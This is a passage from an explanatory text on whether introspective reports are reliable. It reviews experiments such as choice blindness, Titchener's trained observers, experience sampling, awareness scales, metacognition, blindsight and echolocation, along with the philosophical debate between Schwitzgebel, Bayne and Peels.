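Nisbett and Nancy Bellows carried out a fuller test. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor and judged the applicant in four ways. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant or the situation, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected each judgement. Observers who never saw the file predicted the effects from short descriptions. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

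| Judgement of the applicant | Agreement between readers' reports and the real effects | Agreement between readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers' reports about intelligence were very accurate, but so were the observers' predictions, which correlated 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. An accurate explanation of one's own judgement is therefore not necessarily evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who know the general situation.

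### Objections to the tests

Each of these correlations compares group averages for only five facts, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.98 means very little. Averaging also hides differences between individuals. If spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both could report this correctly and the average effect would still be zero. Critics who reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

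*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up once one allows for demand characteristics. It also calls the comparison with observers confounded. For example, subjects and observers might agree because both are responding to the same cues in the questions. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in everyday life.

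The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the most influential reply in the 1980s. They argued that verbal reports can be good data if people say what is passing through their minds during a task, or immediately afterwards while they still remember it. A person multiplying 36 by 24 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", and a researcher can check this against the person's timing and mistakes. By contrast, people who are asked why they did something often have to make inferences about things they never attended to.

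The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can describe the intermediate results of their thinking. The person doing the multiplication can report that "twenty-four" came to mind but not how their memory produced it. Ericsson and Simon's method therefore gives good evidence about the steps a person was aware of, but would miss an influence like the position of the stockings.

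A shopper thinking aloud about the stockings could still have said "this pair feels softer", and that may have been true of how the pair felt to them. If coming to a pair last made it feel softer, then that feeling did persuade the shopper, even though position produced it. Nisbett and Wilson's study shows that shoppers missed the effect of position, but not that all the reasons they gave were irrelevant.

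### Choosing one face and explaining another

The stocking study can't show which shoppers were wrong, but a card trick can show which people are wrong about the reasons for a choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive woman in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked for the reasons. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

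People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent when swaps they identified afterwards were included. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but swaps were no harder to notice in similar-looking pairs than in dissimilar ones. Of those who noticed none of the swaps, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

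Some people gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations *confabulation*. Other people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others.

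Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also invent their reasons when nobody has swapped anything, but a true explanation and an invented one can sound alike. The person was also looking at the wrong face while answering, so "I like her earrings" may be a sincere response to the photograph in hand. It is a mistake only if the person offers it as the reason for the earlier choice.

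The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues had shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents before asking them to try their choice again. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

People who don't report a swap in a choice blindness experiment may still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues found that people's pupils widened more on swapped trials whether or not they reported the swap, and concluded that people detect the mismatch but hesitate to mention it. Wider pupils show that the nervous system responded to the swap, but not necessarily that the person knew about it. But Grassi and colleagues also found behavioural evidence that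 people fail to report swaps they have detected. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Someone who trusts the experimenter may need to be very sure before saying that they have the wrong photograph.

However, politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Vogel, in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that choice blindness persists even when experimenters tell people to look for manipulations. People can also make the opposite mistake: Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected the face they had wanted if they reached it through the wrong action. So their sense of having chosen a face seems to depend on what they did to choose it as well as on what it looked like.

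### What a guided interview adds

In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces but added an interview after one of each person's three swapped choices. The interviewer discouraged people from justifying the choice and asked them to recall what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling when they made it. People noticed 80 per cent of the swaps after the interview. Without it, their results were similar to those of Johansson and colleagues, whose participants had noticed 36 per cent of swaps with unlimited time to choose.

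This is a large improvement, but the interview may not be the only reason for it. In the ordinary trials, people looked at the photograph while explaining their choice, whereas in the interview trials it lay face down while they recalled the face they had chosen. They could therefore rehearse their memory of the right face before seeing the wrong one. A better comparison would keep the photograph face down for just as long while people described their chosen face without guidance.

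Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can gain access to their decision processes with the right kind of help. The detection rate shows that people were better at remembering which woman they chose, but not that they were right about why. Someone who says "I chose her for her smile" could correctly reject the wrong photograph even if the smile had nothing to do with the choice. To test the reason, an experimenter would have to vary the smile across many photographs and see whether that person's choices changed.

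### Comparing the person with an informed outsider

Even if the choices did follow the smile, an outsider might have predicted that they would. The rule is always to compare a person's explanation with one from an informed outsider, and to check both against what actually influenced the person. The same rule applies to language models that explain their own answers.

Suppose someone makes 100 choices between flats that differ in rent, light and distance from work. A researcher can use these choices to calculate how much weight each feature had in them. The person and an outsider then each estimate the three weights. This method avoids the averaging in the Nisbett and Bellows study because it tests one person's explanation against that person's own choices.

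The result of comparing a person's explanation with an outsider's depends on what the outsider knows. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there. A stranger could guess this, since most people enjoy parties for that reason, but only the guest knows whether their worst enemies were there. If the guest explains their enjoyment better than the stranger does, that may be because they know more about their own life, not because they observed what caused the enjoyment. Comparing the guest with a friend who knows the same facts would be a harder test.

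To check experts' reports about their own judgements, Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking them about other people's judgements, or asking before they make their own. A stockbroker who says that earnings matter most to their recommendations may be repeating what they learned in training. If they would say the same about another broker, or before seeing the stocks, their answer is not evidence that they have observed their own thinking.

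If the person and the outsider are both wrong, neither explanation is useful. If both are right, a researcher can rely on the person's explanation but could have got it from the outsider. There is evidence that the person knows something through introspection only when their explanation is more accurate than that of an outsider with the same background information.

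## Whether training, rating scales and confidence make reports better

The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings had no practice in observing their own minds, so early experimental psychologists would not have accepted their reports. Wilhelm Wundt, whose laboratory in Leipzig helped found the field, reputedly refused data from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 laboratory introspections. His student Edward Titchener, who taught at Cornell University, published a training manual of about 1,600 pages between 1901 and 1905. Titchener thought that psychologists should not rely on untrained observers, just as chemists should not leave difficult measurements to untrained assistants.

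### Titchener's observers

Critics usually object that training teaches people what they are supposed to find. Titchener replied that beginners also have theories about their minds and are worse at setting them aside. They also lose concentration, change their standards from trial to trial and don't know what to look for.

One habit his students had to unlearn was the *stimulus error*, which means reporting the object instead of the sensation. If someone touches your forearm with two compass points close together, you may feel a single, slightly spread-out pressure. If you have learned that two points usually feel like this, you might say "two", which correctly describes the compass but not what you felt. A viewer who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and answers "they look equal" makes the same mistake.

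Some of Titchener's exercises had a right answer. When two tones sound together, people can sometimes hear a third, lower one called a difference tone, which is a kind of *combination tone*. On the standard view, it arises because the ear distorts sound slightly. If part of the ear's response is proportional to the square of the incoming signal, tones with an upper frequency U and a lower frequency L are multiplied together, and

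2 cos(2πUt) cos(2πLt) = cos(2π(U − L)t) + cos(2π(U + L)t)

The first term on the right is a tone whose frequency is the difference between the two original frequencies. Titchener started his students with tones of 1,980 and 1,584 Hz, which produce a fairly loud difference tone at 396 Hz, two octaves below the lower of the two original tones. The students then moved on to quieter, shorter and less obvious examples. To check a student's report, the instructor could play several ordinary tones and ask which was closest in pitch to the one the student claimed to hear.

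*Introspective Training Apprehensively Defended* (Schwitzgebel, 2004) asks whether listening for the tone is introspection at all, since it feels just like listening for a faint sound in the room. The paper concludes that the exercise can still train introspection, because it gives people a name for one part of a complicated experience and practice in picking it out. The check works less well when a student hears nothing, because the instructor can't tell from the pitch that physics predicts whether the student has no experience of the tone or has failed to notice it.

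For afterimages, the instructor had no such check. In one exercise, students sat in the dark for five minutes, stared at the bar of a bright window for 20 seconds, then closed their eyes and described the colours that followed. Titchener wrote that beginners' reports were "a mere chaos", but that practised observers agreed on a sequence of blue, green, yellow, red, blue and green. However, he had students repeat the exercise until they gave similar reports every time. Another psychologist, who demanded months of practice, published a very different sequence in 1913. William Berry found no consistent order in the 1920s, and a 1937 study found one fairly close to Titchener's. Psychologists then largely dropped the question without settling it.

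### Thoughts without images

Training also failed to settle early psychologists' dispute over whether thought can occur without sensory imagery. At Würzburg, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues gave experienced observers tasks such as judging weights or answering hard questions, then asked what had gone through their minds. The observers often described thoughts that contained no image, word or bodily sensation. Titchener's observers at Cornell reported faint images and muscular tensions during similar tasks. Titchener concluded that the Würzburg observers had overlooked these, or had made a version of the stimulus error by reporting what the thought was about.

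The Würzburg psychologists could reply that Titchener had trained his observers to find sensations everywhere. Both laboratories had experts, and each could explain away the other's reports. Nobody could calculate whether a thought should contain an image the way they could calculate the pitch of a difference tone. Behaviourists cited such deadlocks as a reason to abandon introspection.

Christopher Monson and Russell Hurlburt argued in 1993 that the two groups of observers had described much the same experiences, and that the experimenters disagreed about what to call them. If so, the observers were more reliable than their reputation suggests, but the experimenters couldn't have worked out which theory was right even from consistent reports.

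Schwitzgebel recommends, with reservations, trying training again. If introspection is a skill, it would be odd to learn it from fifteen minutes of instructions. He suggests training people on afterimages without telling them what sequence to expect. Training would pass a fair test if beginners disagreed and practised observers came to agree.

Training may change the experience as well as the report. Titchener's manual includes line drawings that can seem to bend towards or away from the viewer, and a rule about which way they usually appear to bend. Schwitzgebel's impressions were disorganised until he learned the rule, and afterwards they mostly followed it. He can't tell whether he became more accurate or the rule changed how the drawings looked to him.

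### Catching single moments

Hurlburt's own method, *descriptive experience sampling*, is designed to avoid both theory and generalisation. People carry a device that beeps at random, typically about six times a day. At each beep, they note what they were experiencing just before it. Within a day, an interviewer goes through the notes with them, asking about that moment and discouraging explanations and remarks about what they usually experience. The procedure continues over several days, partly because people's first reports tend to be poor.

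In 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt reported results from 30 students with ten samples each. About a quarter of all the samples included inner speech, but the share for individual students ranged from none to about three quarters. Someone who talked to themselves a quarter of the time would have a 6 per cent chance of reporting no inner speech in ten samples, so a zero is weak evidence that a person lacks it. The same person would have only a 1-in-300 chance of reporting it in seven or more samples, so some of the differences between people are probably real.

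Hurlburt's participants also often report thoughts without words or images, as the Würzburg observers did. Titchener could again object that they had missed something. But sampling can test a claim such as "I always think in words". If the person's samples contain hardly any words, either the generalisation or most of the reports must be wrong, and the generalisation relies far more on memory.

Brain imaging gives the reports some support. In 2016, Hurlburt and colleagues sampled the experiences of five people in a brain scanner. Activity in part of the auditory cortex rose when people reported spontaneous inner speech, but fell when they silently spoke words on instruction. The method therefore seems to detect something real that the usual laboratory task may not reproduce. Five people are too few to show how accurate the reports are in general.

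A *micro-phenomenological interview* examines one past episode in much more detail. The interviewer takes the person back to that episode and leads them through it in order, asking questions that don't suggest an answer, such as "What happened next?" and "How did you know?" The method developed from Pierre Vermersch's work in France, and Petitmengin and colleagues added this kind of guided interview to the choice blindness experiment.

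That experiment is the best evidence for the method, although it tested people's memory of their choices and not the reasons they gave. Repeatedly asking people for more detail may also lead them to report details that were never there, and a longer report can sound more convincing without being more accurate.

### Rating how clear an experience was

Even a simple report can depend on how people give it. Anthony Marcel asked people to blink, press a button and say "yes" if they felt that a faint light had come on. They sometimes gave different answers to the same light. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels, 2016) gives the results, which can be used to calculate sensitivity (d′). In the later trials, people blinked on 78 per cent of trials with a light and 30 per cent of those without, a d′ of about 1.3. They said "yes" on 58 and 40 per cent, a d′ of only about 0.5. When people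 were guessing, the d′ for spoken answers rose to about 1.5.

A more cautious criterion alone would not have lowered d′, so people weren't just being more cautious when they spoke. Peels replies that the light was hard to see and that preparing to blink might improve people's access to it. He may be right that the result doesn't make introspection unreliable in ordinary conditions. But experiments on the limits of awareness also use stimuli that are hard to see, so the form of the report matters there.

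Another problem is that yes-or-no answers leave no room for a vague impression. Ramsøy and Overgaard (2004), in *Introspection and subliminal perception*, introduced the *Perceptual Awareness Scale* to deal with this. They briefly showed people simple shapes, for between 16 and 192 milliseconds, and let them work out their own scale for how clearly they saw them. People generally settled on four steps:

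| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| No experience | No impression of the stimulus, and any answer is a guess |
| Brief glimpse | Something was there, but the person can't say what |
| Almost clear experience | Some aspects are clearer than others, and the person is almost certain of the answer |
| Clear experience | The person sees it unambiguously and has no doubt about the answer |

In later experiments, people answered faster and more accurately when they gave higher ratings. We would expect this if the ratings follow clarity, but confidence ratings would probably show the same pattern. Three of the scale's four descriptions mention how sure people are of their answer, so the scale doesn't completely separate clarity from confidence.

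*Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* adds that researchers often use the scale to ask about the wrong thing. They ask for one rating of "the stimulus", whereas Ramsøy and Overgaard collected separate ratings for colour, shape and position. A person might see clearly that something appeared but have no experience of its colour. If the colour then affects their behaviour, a single rating can't show whether the effect was unconscious. Researchers also change the wording of the labels between experiments, which makes their results hard to compare.

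The most serious objection concerns the criterion. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) asked people to use the scale to report whether a faint square had appeared in a rapid series of patterns. In some sessions, participants heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money if they missed a square. In others, they were penalised for reporting one that wasn't there. Participants were instructed to describe what they actually experienced, whatever the feedback.

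The average criterion was −0.59 when misses were penalised and 0.60 when false alarms were. Sensitivity changed much less, from 1.29 to 1.59. An observer with these average values would report at least a glimpse on about 48 per cent of trials without a square when misses were penalised, but on only 8 per cent when false alarms were. "No experience" therefore meant something different in each condition. If researchers sort brain recordings by people's answers, a strict criterion puts stronger signals in the "unseen" group and makes unconscious processing look greater than a looser one would.

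Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that they never claimed the scale was immune to such shifts. They point out that punishing people for saying they are outgoing would distort a personality test too. They also object to telling participants to choose the lowest rating only if "100% convinced" there was no square, because this asks about confidence instead of experience. Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues answer in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025) that their feedback was truthful, and that criteria also shift without punishment, for example when targets become more common.

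The experiment doesn't show how far ratings drift in ordinary use, since its penalties were deliberately strong. But a study whose conclusion depends on "no experience" being literally true still has the problem, even if researchers acknowledge it. The scale is safer for comparing clearer with less clear experiences under the same instructions and rewards.

### What confidence can show

Researchers can also ask people how confident they are in each answer. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It differs from *metacognitive bias*, the tendency to be confident or doubtful in general. Someone who is highly confident in every answer has no metacognitive sensitivity, however often they are right.

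People can tell their right answers from their wrong ones better on an easy task, so researchers need to allow for how well people do the task itself. In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed doing this with *meta-d′*, the sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual sensitivity, d′, gives the ratio meta-d′/d′.

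Suppose two people do a task with a d′ of 2 and no preference for either answer, so both are right 84 per cent of the time. Both give high confidence to 59 per cent of their right answers. Under signal detection theory, people whose ratings use all the information behind their answers will also give high confidence to 14 per cent of their errors. The first person does, so their meta-d′ is 2 and their ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1. The second gives high confidence to 31 per cent of their errors. An ideal observer would produce that pattern with a d′ of 1.2, so the second person's meta-d′ is 1.2 and their ratio is 0.6, which means their ratings use less information than their answers did.

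Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested the ratio and 16 other measures on large sets of existing data. The ratio still fell slightly when the task was easier and rose slightly when people were more confident overall. A bigger weakness is that a person's score changes from day to day. Scores from different days had a reliability of only 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 would be perfect. Scores from odd and even trials in the same data agreed well if there were at least 100 of each, so too few trials can't fully explain the low reliability across days. One session is therefore a poor way to find out who is good at introspection.

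The ratio also depends on what the experimenter counts as a right answer. If the experimenter scores answers about the Müller-Lyer figure against the lines' measured lengths, a confident and accurate description of how the lines look counts as a confident error.

### Using confidence to separate seeing from deciding

Morgan and colleagues' observers shifted their psychometric curves by always pressing the same button when unsure. Confidence reports may help distinguish such shifts from changes in perception. Gallagher, Suddendorf and Arnold (2019), in *Confidence as a diagnostic tool for perceptual aftereffects*, reasoned that a change in what people see should also change which stimuli they find most uncertain, while a rule for answering when unsure should not.

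They tested this with a display of dots, some drifting left or right and the rest moving at random. After people had watched dots drifting one way, random dots seemed to drift the other way. Reversing the direction of the first display moved the point of subjective equality by about 23 percentage points, measured as the share of dots moving together, and the point of greatest uncertainty by about 20. In a second experiment, people watched random movement and were told which answer to give when unsure. Their answers shifted by 13 to 15 points, but the point of greatest uncertainty moved by only about half a point.

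*The implied motion aftereffect changes decisions, but not confidence*, a 2021 paper by the same researchers, applied the method to still pictures that imply movement. Viewing the pictures changed people's decisions about later movement but not their confidence, which suggests that the pictures did not change how the movement looked.

The test works when people know they are following an arbitrary rule, but other biases can affect confidence too. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, had people judge whether lines were longer or shorter than a reference line. Some saw lines with Müller-Lyer fins, while others saw plain lines in a task where either one answer was correct three times as often as the other or one kind of mistake lost them five times as many points. On some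 trials, people also adjusted another line to match the length they had just seen, without knowing beforehand that they would have to.

Among the 204 people analysed, all three manipulations changed both decisions and confidence, but only the fins changed the reproduced lengths. Being more confident in an answer that is usually correct makes sense, but the penalties also shifted confidence, even though they gave no information about which answer was correct. Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, also found that confidence followed people's biased answers whatever caused the bias.

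The fins did, however, shift confidence more than decisions, while the penalties and unequal frequencies shifted decisions more than confidence. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues suggest that some participants, many of them psychology students, recognised the illusion and corrected their decisions for it. If so, they were making Titchener's stimulus error, which affected their confidence ratings less than their decisions. A shift in confidence alone is weak evidence that appearance has changed, but it is much more informative when compared with the shift in decisions and the results of a reproduction task.

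### Blindsight

The gap between performance and report is especially large in *blindsight*. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people blind in part of their visual field, but some can still identify or locate things there when made to guess, even though they say they see nothing. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues studied a man known as DB, who could point to lights in his blind field and was surprised to learn how well he had done.

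These people are usually thought to have unconscious vision, but they may instead have faint experiences and a very strict criterion for what counts as seeing. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, tested this with GR, a 31-year-old woman who had lost sight in the upper right part of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. She had to say whether a shape was a triangle, circle or square. When she also had to report whether she had seen it, she said "no" to 26 of the 33 shapes in her blind area but identified 12 of those 26 correctly.

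She then repeated the task with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, after many practice trials and discussions of what its ratings meant. This time her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in both the blind and healthy areas. Overgaard and colleagues concluded that her vision in the blind area was poor but conscious, and that yes-or-no answers had hidden this.

The contrast between the two methods is weaker than it looks. Guessing among three shapes would produce at least 12 correct answers out of 26 about one time in eight, so GR's score is little evidence that she could identify the shapes she called unseen. She was also right about six of the seven shapes in that area that she said she had seen. Her yes-or-no answers may therefore have followed her accuracy too, but she said "yes" too rarely to show it. The study makes a good case that some patients described as having blindsight have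 faint experiences, but it can't show that all of them do.

A strict criterion for saying yes doesn't explain every case either. In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured a patient's sensitivity separately from his criterion. He was more sensitive when he had to choose which of two intervals contained a target than when he had to say whether a target was present. People with normal vision showed no such difference. Something other than caution therefore limited the patient's yes-or-no answers.

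Measuring confidence gives a similar result. In 2007, Navindra Persaud and colleagues had a blindsight patient bet on each of his answers. He was right about 70 per cent of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers. Always betting high would have won him more money. Some people avoid large bets even when the odds are good, so this doesn't prove that he had no visual experience. But when betting, he made poor use of information that was good enough to guide his answers.

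### Which claims improve

Training people to report appearances works best when their reports can be checked against something, as with difference tones. The awareness scale lets people describe faint appearances that a "yes" or "no" would hide, but it is better for ranking those appearances than for proving that someone had no experience at all. Confidence ratings mainly measure how well people can tell whether their claims about the world are right, though experimenters can combine them with other measures to help establish a claim about appearance.

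Random sampling helps most with claims about the general character of experience, because people report particular moments instead of relying on a theory of their mental life. Detailed interviews can improve someone's memory of one of those moments. Both methods help less with claims about mental processes, which experimenters still have to test by varying the supposed cause.

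## How far the evidence counts against introspection

Titchener trained his observers because he thought untrained people made mistakes about their own experience. Many philosophers have held that people can't be wrong about their current experience, a view called *infallibilism*. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes argued that he could doubt whether he was really seeing a light or feeling warmth, since he might be dreaming, but could not doubt that he seemed to.

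### Whether such mistakes are possible

Pain is the best example for those who think introspection can be infallible. The philosopher Brie Gertler pinches herself, attends to the feeling and finds it nearly impossible to doubt that it is as it seems. Bayne (2015), in *Introspective Insecurity*, thinks this sense of certainty gives us some reason to trust introspection, much as we trust our eyes until something suggests otherwise. But a claim can be hard to doubt and still be false, and a sharp pinch is one of the easiest cases for introspection.

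In *The illusion of conscious experience*, François Kammerer discusses a student who is joining a fraternity. The other members blindfold him and tell him that a razor is about to cut his throat. He feels something touch his throat and judges that he is in pain, then realises that he feels only cold, because they have used an icicle. Plausibly, he was briefly wrong about a sensation he was having at that moment. An infallibilist could say that his fear made the icicle hurt at first, but would need a reason other than infallibilism itself.

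Some claims about one's own mind are certain to be true, such as the thought "I am thinking". But Schwitzgebel points out that "This sentence has five words" is also true whenever someone says it, as is "I'm holding two flags" whenever someone signals it in semaphore. Thinking or expressing such a claim makes it true, even if the person produced it at random. The certainty of these claims therefore gives no support to others, such as "I'm not angry" or "I can see the whole desk clearly".

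Schwitzgebel also uses Descartes's example of dreaming against him. Dreamers accept absurdities, for example that a seal is their sister. If they can be that confused, they might also judge that they are experiencing red when they are not.

### The case for widespread error

These cases suggest that people can be wrong about their current experience. Schwitzgebel's main claim is much stronger, and his argument for it goes roughly like this:

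1. People who reflect calmly and carefully on their current experience disagree about its basic features, or change their minds about them.
2. They disagree about the experience itself, and not just about what to call it.
3. People's experiences don't differ enough for everyone to be right.
4. So some people are badly wrong, even in conditions that suit introspection.
5. This happens with emotion, sight and thought, so introspection of current experience is untrustworthy in general.

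One of his examples is the people who changed their minds about how much of a desk looks clear at once. Another comes from a 2002 seminar in Santa Cruz, California, where philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond inner speech, mental images and feelings. At the end, 17 said that it does and 8 that it doesn't. If they all understood the question in the same way and had similar minds, at least 8 of these 25 specialists were wrong about their own experience of thinking, even after a week of discussing it.

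Schwitzgebel doubts that the two groups' experiences differed so much, since nothing in their behaviour or physiology suggests it. Bayne agrees, but thinks the dispute may be largely verbal. Philosophers differ over whether to apply the term "phenomenal consciousness" to more than sensations and images. We can't tell from the poll whether the 25 respondents disagreed about their experience or about the term.

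For emotion, Schwitzgebel relies on questions that most people find surprisingly hard, such as whether their present mood is entirely a feeling in the body. He also says that his wife sometimes tells him he is angry about having to do the dishes. He looks for the anger, sincerely fails to find it, and later decides that she was right. Bayne responds to the hard questions by suggesting that boredom, anxiety and irritation may blend into one another, so that our words for them don't fit what we feel. This could explain why someone can't say which of the three they feel, but not why Schwitzgebel would miss anger that his wife can see. However, an angry face doesn't prove that the person feels angry at that moment, so the story is only weak evidence of a mistake about experience.

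The last step of the argument is the weakest. Schwitzgebel accepts that people rarely go wrong about strong pains or bright colours, but says that generalising only from these "rigs the game". Bayne answers that generalising only from the hard cases does the same. Neither has a random sample of introspective claims, so neither can say what share are false. Schwitzgebel doesn't want to abandon introspection, and calls himself "a despairing and conflicted friend" of it in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013).

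### Dreams, images and the edges of vision

Peels examines five arguments based on experiments, including Marcel's study of blinks and spoken answers, and concludes that they either don't concern introspection or don't show that it is unreliable.

One argument against introspection concerns dreams. In a 1942 questionnaire, 29 per cent of people reported dreaming in colour, compared with 81 per cent in Schwitzgebel's 2003 questionnaire. Films had changed from black and white to colour in the meantime, and Schwitzgebel thinks it unlikely that dreams had changed with them. Peels replies that people who fill in a questionnaire are remembering their dreams, not introspecting. When researchers in 1962 woke people during REM sleep, the stage best known for vivid dreams, the sleepers reported colour in 83 per cent of their dreams. Nobody had done this in the black-and-white era, so we can't tell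 whether people would have given different reports then. Peels is right that the questionnaires measure memory, but they still give reason for caution about claims about the general character of experience, because those claims also depend on memory.

Another argument is about mental images. Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table and published the results in 1880. Some described a bright, detailed scene, while others said they had no image at all. If these reports are accurate, we might expect people with vivid images to be better at tasks such as rotating a shape in their heads. Schwitzgebel lists 21 studies that found no link between reported imagery and performance, 10 that found a link and 13 with mixed results.

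Peels thinks these results are too mixed to rule out a link, and doubts that rotating a shape requires a *vivid* image. He adds that people can compare their images only with other images of their own. Two people with the same image might therefore rate it 2 and 5 on a seven-point scale without either being wrong. This is a good defence of each person's honesty and even accuracy, but it also means that a researcher can learn very little from a rating of 2 about how that person's images differ from anyone else's.

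Peels's reply about the edges of vision is less convincing. He says that people who think they see a whole scene in detail at once are right about how it seems to them. But one could defend any claim about experience this way, however strong the evidence against it. "It seems to them" would then mean little more than "they believe it", and nobody denies that they believe it.

### Hearing silent objects

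Echolocation is a better test of Schwitzgebel's argument because experimenters can measure the ability separately from what people say about it. Echolocation means detecting silent objects by how they reflect or block sound, as bats do. In 1944, Michael Supa and colleagues had blind and blindfolded people walk towards a large board and stop just before touching it. After about 30 trials, the sighted participants were roughly as accurate as the blind ones. Everyone did worse in socks and worse still with earplugs. When the experimenters played noise into the participants' ears, the participants walked into the board every time.

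One blind participant was sure that he sensed obstacles through his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He gave up this belief only after a long series of experiments and several collisions. Many blind people shared this belief, and the ability became known as "facial vision". They were wrong about the process, because blocking people's ears ruined their performance and covering the rest of their faces with cloth did not. But they may have been right that they felt something. In a 1986 study by H. Ono and colleagues, many people reported pressure on their faces even though they knew they were relying on sound.

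Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000), in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience*, argue that people are also grossly mistaken about what they hear. Most sighted people doubt that they can hear silent objects. But if you close your eyes and hiss while moving a hand towards your mouth, the sound changes, and you can probably tell roughly where the hand is. Schwitzgebel and Gordon say that people who try this are surprised by their experience as well as their ability. To the two of them, at least, it felt like noticing something that had been there all along.

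Peels gives three answers. First, "I can't echolocate" is a general belief about an ability, and people probably hold it because they don't remember ever doing it. Second, people who never think about echoes don't judge that they hear none, so they have overlooked something without believing anything false. Third, there may be no separate experience of echoes to overlook. People hear their own voices change and their brains use the change, but nobody denies hearing the voice.

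The first two answers don't help with someone who holds a book in front of their face, talks to it and says, "I can't hear the book." That is a sincere claim about a current experience, but Schwitzgebel and Gordon think it is usually false. They argue that objects don't divide neatly into those that make sounds and those that only reflect them. When Schwitzgebel claps loudly, for example, his steel bookcase rings for about half a second. But the person with the book could be hearing only a voice that the book has changed, and nobody has found a way to test whether they hear the book as well.

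In a laboratory, Schwitzgebel used echoes to tell whether a triangle, circle or square was in front of him, and was right in nine of ten trials. The chance of doing that well by guessing is about 1 in 2,800. Yet he isn't sure whether a square *sounds* square to him. The experiments are strong evidence that people can be wrong about what they can do and how they do it, but they don't establish that anyone is wrong about how things sound to them.

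### Why some claims are safer than others

Bayne and Maja Spener took a position between these two in 2010, arguing that the reliability of introspection depends on its subject matter. It is hard to say which introspective claims are reliable without just listing the ones that feel obvious.

Bayne argues that claims about appearance, which rest on a single act of attention, are better supported than claims about the general character of experience. On this view, Dennett's card trick counts only against the claim that a wide area always looks sharp, because people holding the card just off centre don't claim to see it sharply.

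He also notes that some introspective judgements come with a matching inclination to judge something about the world. Someone who says they are having a visual experience of a red tomato is usually also ready to say that there is a red tomato in front of them. A judgement about whether thinking has an experience of its own comes with no matching inclination, which could be why people find it harder to make and to agree on.

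*Cognitive Phenomenology*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes the claims that people typically know by introspection as simple ones about what a particular mental state is actually like. "The top line looks longer" is therefore a much better candidate for introspective knowledge than the claim that one kind of experience could never be explained by another, which is general, complex and about what is possible.

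### Checking an experience that nobody else can inspect

An experimenter can't test introspection the way you would test kitchen scales with a known weight, because they can't place a known experience in someone's mind and see whether the person reports it correctly. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described this as a problem of calibration, which involves finding out under what conditions introspection works and what kinds of facts it gets right.

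In *Calibrating Introspection*, Spener (2015) proposes testing introspection through everyday tasks that depend on it. A birdwatcher focuses binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy and turning the wheel until they look sharp. She doesn't think the bird itself is fuzzy, so her judgement is about how it looks. If she can regularly focus the binoculars this way, we have reason to trust those judgements. Similarly, people decide between a large and a small pizza partly by judging how hungry they feel.

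The tasks also show how precise the judgements are. People who order a pizza often leave a bite or want slightly more, so they can probably tell whether they are very or only moderately hungry, but not how hungry they are to the nearest mouthful. Focusing binoculars requires knowing whether things look sharp, but not how many degrees of the visual field look sharp at once. Spener concludes that introspection works well for such "middle-of-the-road" judgements, but is a poor way to answer questions like the one about degrees.

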